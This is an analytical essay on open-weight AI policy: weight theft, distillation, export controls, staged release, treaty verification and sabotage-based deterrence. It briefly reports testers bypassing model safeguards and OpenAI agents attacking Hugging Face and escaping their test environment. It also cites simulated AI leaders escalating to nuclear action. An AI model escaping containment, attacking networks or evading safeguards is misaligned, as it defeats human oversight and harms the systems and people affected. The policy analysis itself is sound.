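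A government can order companies under its laws not to publish a model. It can also make hosting sites take one down, but that doesn't affect the copies users already have. American export rules generally exempt published software, and a voluntary White House framework for AI leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Even a strict American law would not bind Z.ai or Moonshot, and only the Chinese government could stop them from publishing.

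### Theft

There is little public evidence of stolen weights, partly because a company may not notice that someone has copied a file and has little reason to announce a theft. In the best-known leak, in 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model on a public forum about a week after Meta gave them to approved researchers. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centres, which could help a competitor train its own models, though they were not weights.

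Someone who steals an AI model's weights can use the model without the long wait that follows the theft of a bomb design. Soviet spies obtained the design of the Nagasaki bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to produce the plutonium and build a copy.

Security rules should meet less resistance than a ban on publishing, because developers also want to protect their weights. In May 2025 Anthropic began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. If a company caps outgoing traffic at one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte file takes more than 11 days to leave, which gives the company time to notice. The cap is less effective against a patient thief or an employee with physical access. RAND, an American research institute, concluded in 2024 that developers could not yet protect weights against the most capable states and would probably need help from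 national security agencies to do so.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer asks the stronger model many questions, records the answers, and adjusts the weaker model's weights until its answers are similar. Companies do this openly with their own models. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, produced largely with its R1 model, to improve the reasoning of several smaller models, which it then published.

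Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks its terms of service. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with all three and lobbies for tighter chip controls, so its account deserves some caution. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. Distillation therefore adds skills to a model that has already been through the long general training, which still needs many chips. It does so for a small fraction of what the first developer spent working out those skills.

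A company can check its customers' identities, limit how much they use, hide the model's intermediate reasoning and close suspicious accounts. But because it sells the model's answers, it can't stop all distillation without turning away real customers. It also has no control over answers that users have posted online.

Distillation may also pass on some abilities better than others. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test new models for their governments. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was significantly weaker than the newest leading models at cyber tasks, although it had just topped a major coding leaderboard. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. That is plausible, because closed models refuse many cyber requests and so give a competitor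 few answers to learn from. However, outsiders can't see exactly how Moonshot trained the model.

### How far behind are the open models?

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index of general ability. It reported in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also differ by about 8 points, but they came out more than eight months apart, so a gap in points doesn't correspond to a fixed number of months. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest open models in the data, is 148 to 159 points, which is wider than the 8-point gap between open and closed models.

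UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers only cyber ability. The institute gave models 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months before. In a longer test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute gives the longer test less weight because it has few such networks and no one was defending them.

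| Measured by | Date | What it compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, cited by National Law Review | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro against the best models | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

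The estimates come from different tests, so comparing them can't show a trend. UK AISI's own figures do show one, since it measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025. The seven-month average quoted earlier for Chinese models covers a longer period and compares countries, not open and closed models.

An open model that is only a few months behind closed models can still be much less capable if the closed models have just improved sharply. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, even though it was only months behind them. UK AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warned that its figures can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

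### Restricting only the newest models

Suppose a government restricts any model better than the best open one. If open models stay four to seven months behind the best models, the restriction will stop covering each new ability about half a year after it first appears. On that schedule, an open model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Running a model of that level also gets easier with time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year of their release.

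Like the chip controls, this policy only delays a danger, and repairing software in the meantime may take longer than it seems. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on flaws in the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each, after developers had published the repairs but before users had received them. Defenders therefore have to both write repairs and get them installed within the half-year. Six months may be enough to repair a browser, but it is far too short for other dangers, such as a new disease that requires building vaccine factories.

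The restriction also hurts the country that imposes it. Its companies can't sell their best product, while customers can download a Chinese model that is nearly as good.

### Born secret

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted all information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons from the moment it existed, even if a private citizen had worked it out without seeing a government document. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

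The best-known court test of the doctrine came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article on how hydrogen bombs work that Howard Morland had written from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked the article, but while the magazine was appealing, a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case and the article appeared. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the doctrine is constitutional.

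Nuclear secrecy could survive such leaks because governments did not rely on it alone. Anyone who read Morland's article still had no plutonium.

### The encryption disputes

Encryption software required no material equivalent to plutonium, so anyone with a copy and an ordinary computer could use it. The US government nevertheless classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it.

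In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting messages, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book. The government exempted printed books from its export controls, and a reader in another country could scan the pages and rebuild the program.

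Daniel Bernstein, a former graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had devised. The State Department told him he needed an arms exporter's licence, and in 1995 he sued. In *Bernstein v. United States*, the trial court held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and that the licensing system unlawfully let officials block its publication in advance. An appeals panel agreed, two to one, in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case. The government loosened its rules in January 2000, before they had done so, and the case produced no binding precedent.

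Commercial pressure probably did as much as the courts to loosen the export controls on encryption. American companies could generally export only weak encryption, while foreign competitors sold strong products. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message protected by Netscape's export version in eight days. Banks and online shops needed stronger encryption, and the industry lobbied Congress until the administration relented.

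Model weights are closer to encryption software than to bomb designs, because the file is the working product. But the legal argument that source code is speech may not extend to weights. Programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas, whereas nobody can read a trillion weights, and a court might decide they are more like a machine than speech. Strong encryption also mainly protects its users, while the public benefit of spreading a model that is good at breaking into networks is less obvious.

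### An export rule for weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 limited chip exports and required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that anyone who steals weights can instantly copy them anywhere in the world. Foreign customers could still use the models over the internet, because the rule added no restrictions on that.

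According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the export control applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a level the bureau thought no existing model had reached. It exempted published weights and any closed model trained with less computation than the largest published one. The second exemption was sensible, because there is little point in guarding a model that is weaker than one anybody can download. But it meant that one very large open release, anywhere in the world, could exempt every closed model trained with less computation.

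The amount of computation used in training was also a poor guide to a model's ability. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. If those estimates are right, the rule would have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5, which scores slightly higher on Epoch's index. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 scores within two points of GPT-5 and used about an eleventh of the computation.

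The Commerce Department dropped the control on weights along with the rest of the rule. In May 2025 it said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The November 2026 rule on renting chips formally removed the control, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

By then the government had also used export law to cut off foreign nationals' online access to AI models whose weights had not been sent anywhere. Its order to Anthropic on 12 June 2026 barred the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including, Fortune (2026) reports, its own non-citizen employees. The 2025 rule had controlled where companies could send weights but had not restricted online access. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, calls the June order the first known American use of export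 controls of this kind.

Anthropic shut off both models for everyone the same day. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). The order worked immediately because Anthropic controlled access to the models. A similar order to Z.ai, even from its own government, could not have taken GLM-5.2 away from people who had already downloaded it.

### Should developers publish weights?

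Supporters of open release worry that if a handful of companies own all the best models and keep them closed, those companies and their governments will decide who may use them. Soon after the June order, President Macron of France warned at the G7 summit about what would happen if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, which nobody can do to a model that has already been downloaded.

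Open models also have practical benefits, and UK AISI describes several in the same report that warns about the risks. A user can run an open model privately, adapt it, and know that its maker won't change or withdraw it. Outside researchers can examine the weights, which some safety research requires. Open models can also cost less to use. One run of the institute's network test cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Defenders can use open models too. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July, used GLM-5.2 in its defence.

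The main argument against publishing a model is that publication can't be reversed. A company that later discovers a dangerous ability can't withdraw the copies in circulation or add safeguards to them, and users can remove the safeguards that came with the model. UK AISI's testers had little difficulty getting past the safeguards on the open models they tried. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, Sebastian Mallaby says his greatest concern is a Chinese developer publishing a model as capable as Mythos, which would make it available to every criminal organisation in the world. He thinks Washington is so focused on staying ahead of China that it has nothing to say about this risk.

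Developers often argue that a new release adds little to what people can already download. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, for example, it trained them to be as capable as possible in biology, to see how much harm a malicious user might do. It found that another open model already scored about as well, and concluded that the release would add little risk. This comparison is a reasonable way to judge one release, but if every developer compares its model with the last one published, the risk can rise in small steps without anyone deciding that the total is acceptable.

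For most models, the benefits of openness probably outweigh the harm. But when a model has a serious new ability, publishing it too early is riskier than waiting six months, because the developer can still publish later but can't undo a release.

### Giving it to defenders first

In a staged release, the developer first gives a small group of vetted users access to a model, usually people who can repair the flaws the model finds, and admits others later. Anthropic released Mythos this way. It also sold Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to limit the model's use for certain cybersecurity tasks.

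Limiting a model to vetted users works only if they can use it without getting its weights, as the LLaMA leak shows. Limiting access also makes distillation harder, because competitors without access can't collect the model's answers.

Control is weakest over the public version. The June order followed a report that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written evidence. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. If testers keep finding ways around them, the distinction between the public and restricted versions will have little practical effect.

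Someone also has to choose the users, and so far the US government has done this case by case. Mallaby calls its decisions on Mythos chaotic and points out that OpenAI also had a powerful model but received no such order. He would give a federal agency the power to test every leading model before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does with drugs. That would be fairer to the companies, but it would still not cover models published in China.

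Staged release can make use of the few months before an open model catches up, provided that the people who need to repair software have access to the restricted model. In July 2026 Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions. A French hospital running the same software as an approved American one could not use Mythos to check it, but someone with an equally capable open model could attack both hospitals.

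## Could a treaty on AI be verified, and would rivals sign it?

Export controls do not require the consent of the country they restrict, but they do not cover a model that Chinese engineers train on Chinese chips. A treaty could cover that model, but only if China agreed to it and other countries could check that China complied. The United States tried to reach such an agreement on nuclear technology in 1946, when it was the only country with the bomb.

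### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a group of State Department advisers, including Robert Oppenheimer, finished the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They doubted that inspection alone could keep countries from building bombs, because if a government could lawfully own an enrichment plant, inspectors would have to work out what it meant to do with the uranium. The report proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Any government with such a plant would then be in breach, whatever its reason, so inspectors would only have to find the plant.

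Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's delegate, presented a tougher version to the United Nations that June. Violators would face certain punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only after the authority was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then settle the details of control later, so the United States would have to disarm before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the United States still had bombs. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining,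 but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement.

Even if both sides had carried out the plan in full, the United States would have stayed ahead, because American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb. In one study Hatz reviewed, Boudreaux and colleagues blame the plan's failure on Soviet fear of permanent American dominance, and infer that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe, also in her review, cite a wider range of causes: Cold War tensions, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics.

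Stalin had ordered a bomb ten months before Baruch spoke, and he may have been unwilling to let foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union on any terms. If the timetable was the obstacle, negotiators on AI can design a fairer one, but if Stalin objected to openness itself, they need ways to check compliance that reveal less.

An AI agreement could favour either side, depending on what it limits. The United States has more reason to refuse a cap on the size of training runs, which would hold back the leading country while the other caught up to the cap. China has more reason to refuse a rule about who may own advanced chips, because that would keep the trailing country behind.

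Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the Baruch Plan with the NPT, which they think became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. They doubt the major powers will reach a broad agreement on AI until those powers share some idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

### What the proposals would restrict, and what they offer

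Altman's proposed agency would inspect the most advanced AI systems directly. Haydn Belfield of Google DeepMind proposes that an international agency examine governments instead, and certify countries that regulate their leading AI developers well enough. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the NPT, only certified countries could import advanced chips.

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", proposes that member countries regulate their own AI developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and together withhold chips and other essential inputs from countries that don't join. The "NPT+" proposed by Nicholas Emery-Xu and his co-authors would combine limits on the spread of dangerous AI with rules on how the countries that have it may use it. According to Hatz, they also revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of full international control, while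 admitting that it would require states to give up a good deal of sovereignty and has no modern precedent.

Under a slowdown deal, the leading developers themselves would agree not to train models beyond a certain size, or to increase the size only at an agreed pace. Auditors would work inside each company with access to its code, staff and computing records. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, drafted the strictest version in 2025. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of what DeepSeek used for V3, and would require governments to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips.

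| Proposal | What it would restrict | What inspectors would examine | What members would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's agency | Deployment and security of the most capable systems | The systems, through audits and tests | No licences or audits for models below the threshold |
| Belfield's chip regime | Chip imports by uncertified countries | Each country's regulation of its developers | Access to advanced chips |
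| Chips for Peace | Risky development at home; supplies to outsiders | Members' regulation and exports | A share in the benefits of AI |
| NPT+ | The spread of dangerous AI, and its use by those who have it | Transfers and use | Limits on what the leading states may do with AI |
| Slowdown deal | The size or pace of training | Companies, from the inside | Assurance that competitors are slowing down too |

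According to the *Foreign Affairs* article that Minval translated, the most ambitious of these plans assume a nuclear-style system would both reduce the harm from AI and help the United States keep its lead. The Soviet Union refused much the same combination in 1946. Belfield's plan could avoid this problem if China could earn certification and then buy any chips it wanted, but Washington would have to accept that.

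The plans that offer benefits face a difficulty the NPT did not have. In the 1960s a country that wanted a power reactor had to get it from one of a few suppliers, so a promise of help was valuable. Today a country that wants AI can download a strong Chinese model for free. Xi has also proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). An American-led club would have to offer something scarcer, such as chips or the newest closed models. Emery-Xu and his co-authors also warn that a club of advanced states can deepen the divide between members and everyone else, a complaint non-nuclear states have long made about the nuclear regime.

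### Declaring data centres and counting chips

Suppose governments agree to ban training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Each would first declare the location, power supply and number of chips of its large data centres. Other governments could check these declarations against satellite images, building permits and electricity use. This is possible now, and independent analysts already estimate the capacity of the largest sites from the cooling equipment visible on their roofs.

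It would work less well against a government that was willing to wait. About 8,000 H100s, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, could complete 10²⁶ operations in a year. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the site needs about 11 megawatts. That is just over a hundredth of the power needed by the Amazon campus mentioned earlier, and many ordinary data centres use as much. With 40,000 chips the run would take about ten weeks, but the site would draw 56 megawatts. A government that cheated could therefore finish sooner only by using a larger site, which others are more likely to notice, while a slower run would give them more time to detect it.

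Inspectors would then count the chips. Because so few factories make advanced chips, each one could leave with a recorded serial number, and its owner could report every sale. Inspectors would not have to look at them all. Suppose that a country has registered 100,000 chips and secretly moved 8,000 of them elsewhere. An inspector who asks to see n chips, chosen at random from the register, has a chance of

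1 − 0.92ⁿ

of picking at least one that is missing. With 36 chips the chance is 95 percent. If only 1,000 chips had gone, the inspector would need to ask for about 300.

Inspectors could do this with existing technology. The register is the weak point because it would omit smuggled and secretly made chips. It would also rely on owners to report chips they bought before it began. Chips become outdated after several years, so the register would gradually cover most of the useful ones. But each year of delay in starting it adds to the number of chips for which inspectors must rely on owners' reports.

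### Checking what the chips compute

Even if inspectors had counted every chip in a declared data centre, its operator could still break the rule, because chips that run a permitted model for customers can also train a forbidden one. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student at Harvard, described one way to check. Each chip would occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the weights it was using. The developer would keep a log of the training run, including the data, the program and saved copies of the weights. An inspector would pick some chips at random, read their fingerprints and ask for the matching part of the log. The inspector could then repeat a short stretch of the training to confirm that the log was genuine, and the log would show how much computation the run had used.

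Nobody has used this method between rival governments. Chips can add up the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results, so an honest developer's fingerprints may not match exactly. The inspector also needs the developer's data and code, which are among its most valuable secrets, and must repeat the work on a computer that both governments trust.

Other researchers propose monitoring the traffic between chips. When thousands of chips train one model, they constantly exchange updates, whereas a few chips can serve a customer on their own. A device on the cables could therefore limit or record the traffic without reading it. DeepSeek's success with the H800, a chip with slow connections, suggests that developers can partly design around such a limit. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from serving customers, because a model trained this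 way produces huge numbers of answers, much as it would for customers, and learns from the ones that score well.

Fujimoto and Benz, researchers at the American government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, doubt that arms control is ready for AI (*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026). They contrast AI with a case from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, a missile that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one. Experts on both sides could check that measurement against an objective standard. But no measurement of an AI model shows in advance whether it will do harm, and research into how models work internally has not produced evidence that all experts would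 accept.

The objection is strong against a treaty that bans dangerous models but much weaker against one that limits computation, because an inspector can count operations without understanding the model. However, better algorithms would steadily make a limit on computation less effective.

Mauricio Baker, who studied the record of nuclear verification in 2023, was more hopeful. He concluded that inspectors of large AI clusters would face problems no worse than those nuclear inspectors had handled, as long as governments prepared in advance. The main technical task was to find an affordable way to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets. In 2025, writing for RAND, he and several co-authors described six ways to check compliance, with enough overlap that one could fail without ruining the system. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to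 them, and three depend on people. Baker and his co-authors cautioned that engineers had yet to build or properly test much of the equipment.

Both governments would also have to trust the equipment. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which the company denied installing. A regulator with those suspicions would be unlikely to accept an American monitoring chip. Separate monitoring devices that engineers from both countries design and take apart together look more promising, though they would need protection against tampering by the data centre's owner.

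### Asking staff and watching from outside

A large training run involves many engineers, and some of them would know if it broke a treaty. Inspectors could interview them in private, and governments could offer rewards and asylum to whistleblowers. This needs no new technology, and it has worked before, as when a defecting scientist helped to end Taiwan's nuclear programme.

This method depends on whether people dare to talk. Before the 2003 war, many Iraqi scientists refused to meet UN inspectors without an official present. A Chinese engineer whose family lives in China would have similar reasons for caution, and an American working on a secret military project could go to prison for speaking. The method may also become less effective as companies hand more of their research to AI systems, because fewer people will then know what a project involves.

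Governments would also keep watching from outside. Fujimoto and Benz note that governments already use satellites and electronic surveillance to monitor arms agreements. For AI, they could also track purchases of transformers and cooling equipment, or test any model that a suspected cheat released. Researchers are studying whether they can tell what a data centre is doing from its pattern of power use, since a big training run makes thousands of chips speed up and pause together, while customer demand rises and falls with the time of day. An operator could disguise the pattern by running useless calculations during the pauses, but this would use extra electricity.

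In late 2026, governments could verify where the big data centres are and roughly how many registered chips are in them. Verifying what the chips are doing would still require more access than any rival has granted.

### Why arms control is rare

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman try to explain why rivals seldom agree to limit arms. An arms race often leaves both sides poorer and no safer, so both should prefer a deal that keeps the same balance at lower cost. They argue that the obstacle is inspection, which shows whether a country is complying but also where its weapons are and how to attack them. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection reveals enough to catch cheating without making the inspected country much easier to defeat.

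In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein had reason to fear that UN weapons inspectors in Iraq would help the United States attack him, and American intelligence did use the inspections to listen to the communications of the units that protected him. When he obstructed the inspectors, he convinced other governments that he was hiding weapons.

An AI data centre has similar secrets. Inspectors who could read its logs might learn how to copy its best model or find a weakness that would let them break in. The danger is greater than at a missile base, because an inspector who got hold of the model's weights would have the model itself, not just information about it. Much research on verification therefore aims to build devices that reveal only one fact, such as whether a run exceeded the limit. If such devices worked, the obstacle Coe and Vaynman describe would be much smaller.

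In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that agreements on a dual-use technology are hardest to reach when outsiders can't easily tell its military and civilian versions apart and it is deeply embedded in a country's economy and armed forces. Inspectors have to look more closely to find a violation when the two versions look alike, and if the technology is everywhere, a close look exposes many other things the country wants to keep private.

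AI meets both conditions, because there is no clear line between peaceful and military models and AI has uses across the whole economy. But the theory applies less strongly to the largest training runs. Only a few organisations carry them out, at sites that inspectors could visit without inspecting the rest of the economy. An agreement limited to those sites would have a better chance than one on military AI in general.

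### When does cheating pay?

No inspection system catches every cheat, and it doesn't need to. Suppose that a government gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if others catch it, compared with keeping the agreement. If the probability of detection is p, cheating is worth on average

(1 − p) × G − p × L.

That is negative, so a government does better to comply, when

p > G ÷ (G + L).

With a gain of 4 and a loss of 6, inspectors need to catch a cheat more than 40 percent of the time.

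Detection does not always lead to punishment, however. Suppose that other governments punish only one detected violation in four, but that discovery still ends the cheat's advantage. The average loss falls from 6 to 1.5, and the required probability of detection rises to 4 ÷ 5.5, or about 0.73. If a cheat that goes unpunished also keeps what it gained, the chance of being both caught and punished, p ÷ 4, must exceed 0.40. That would require p to be above 1.6, which is impossible, so even perfect inspectors could not deter cheating.

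Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. If three independent checks each have a 30 percent chance of catching a violation, together they have a 66 percent chance (1 − 0.7³), and a fourth raises that to 76 percent. Real checks are not fully independent, so the true figures would be lower. For example, a government that hides a data centre from satellites will probably keep its chips off the register too.

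The formula also shows why superintelligence is a hard case for a treaty. If its owner could dominate every rival, the gain from cheating might be 54 on the same scale, and inspectors would need to catch more than 90 percent of violations. The owner might also be too powerful to punish, so the violation would have to be detected while the model was still in training, and someone would have to be ready to stop the run by pressure or sabotage. Governments that expect AI to bring only gradual advantages would find an agreement much easier to keep.

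Nobody can measure G and L for a real government, and leaders don't decide by calculating averages. The formula is still useful for comparing reforms. In this example, raising the share of detections that lead to punishment from a quarter to half would cut the required probability from 0.73 to 0.57, and would probably cost less than a new generation of monitoring chips.

### Where the US-China talks stand

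The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about incidents, but they have announced no limits on what either may build. Trump and Xi agreed to a formal dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. It was to be the first of its kind under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reported that some Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage, and that they expected it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway.

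During Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their statements, quoted side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical except on two points. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026". The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, while the Chinese statement calls it AI. When asked about the name, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

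On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the talks to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Jeffrey Ding's study of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety, which Hatz describes, found that sharing the more complex technologies took close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. This suggests that general advice on testing AI should be fairly easy to exchange. Detailed tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons would be more useful but harder to share, since the other side can learn from them what to build.

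The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but mentions no military rule. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement after the talks included such a rule either. It is unclear whether the presidents' conversation was the exchange due by November. Xinhua's account mentions no separate session of the dialogue and no agreed testing methods.

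The understanding extends one from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The article also raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has explained that, or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

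Monitoring would be nearly hopeless in any case. An inspector might confirm that a weapons system has a button for a human to press, but could not confirm that the officer thinks before pressing it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

Such a promise may hold without inspectors if each side has its own reasons to keep it. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which five language models played national leaders in a simulated crisis. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. The models are old and the crisis was fictional, but a government that read the results would hesitate to let software start a war, whatever its rival did. In terms of the formula, the gain from cheating is small or negative,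 so even a low chance of detection is enough to deter it. But Liao noted that China's armed forces want AI in order to decide faster than their opponents, and a government that expected to lose by waiting for a human would be tempted to cheat.

A limit on training would be much harder to agree on, because each government believes it has a lot to gain from better models. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department had announced new restrictions on the chips that Chinese companies can rent abroad. The United States was also in the lead in 1946, but then it offered international control and the Soviet Union refused. In 2026 it is rejecting global rules,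 while Xi calls for more international cooperation, under which China would give up less as long as it is behind.

Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control on AI, and suggest that governments begin with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness without limiting anyone's weapons. The incident channel is one such measure. Starting this way doesn't rule out a later treaty, since the hotline between Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, nine years before the first treaty limiting their missiles. But the channel will be useful only if governments report incidents that embarrass them. If another American model escaped its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July, a prompt warning could help China defend its networks, but it would also reveal to Beijing what the model can do. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

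## Could threats of attack restrain AI development?

A threat can restrain a country that would not consent to a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each threatened to destroy the other if it attacked, and neither attacked. Some writers now propose that rival states restrain AI similarly by threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects.

### What assured destruction requires

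Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which two countries can each destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Enough weapons must survive the first strike to hit back, so both superpowers spread theirs among submarines, bombers and missiles on land. Suppose that a country keeps 200 warheads in separate places, and that an attack has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attack destroys all of them with a probability of only

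0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

Even a nearly perfect attack would probably leave at least one warhead, which is enough to destroy a city.

The victim must also know who attacked, which is fairly easy with missiles because satellites detect the launch. And the retaliation must do more damage than any government would accept. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, thought it would be enough to be able to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry.

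Both sides have to remain vulnerable, which is why the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences. In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon notes that American missile defences and the US withdrawal from the treaty appear to have encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield can stop.

### Sabotage instead of retaliation

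Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence for AI that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tries to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. Because every state expects this, all should be deterred from trying.

The sabotage would escalate in steps, to give the developer a chance to back down. A rival might begin by secretly corrupting a training run, then openly attack data centres with cyberweapons, then bomb them. It could finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Governments would tell each other which projects they considered intolerable, and would build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few civilians.

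Under MAD, a country can own thousands of warheads without being attacked, and its enemy retaliates only if it fires them. Rivals following MAIM would attack a country for the AI it was developing, before it had used the technology against anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

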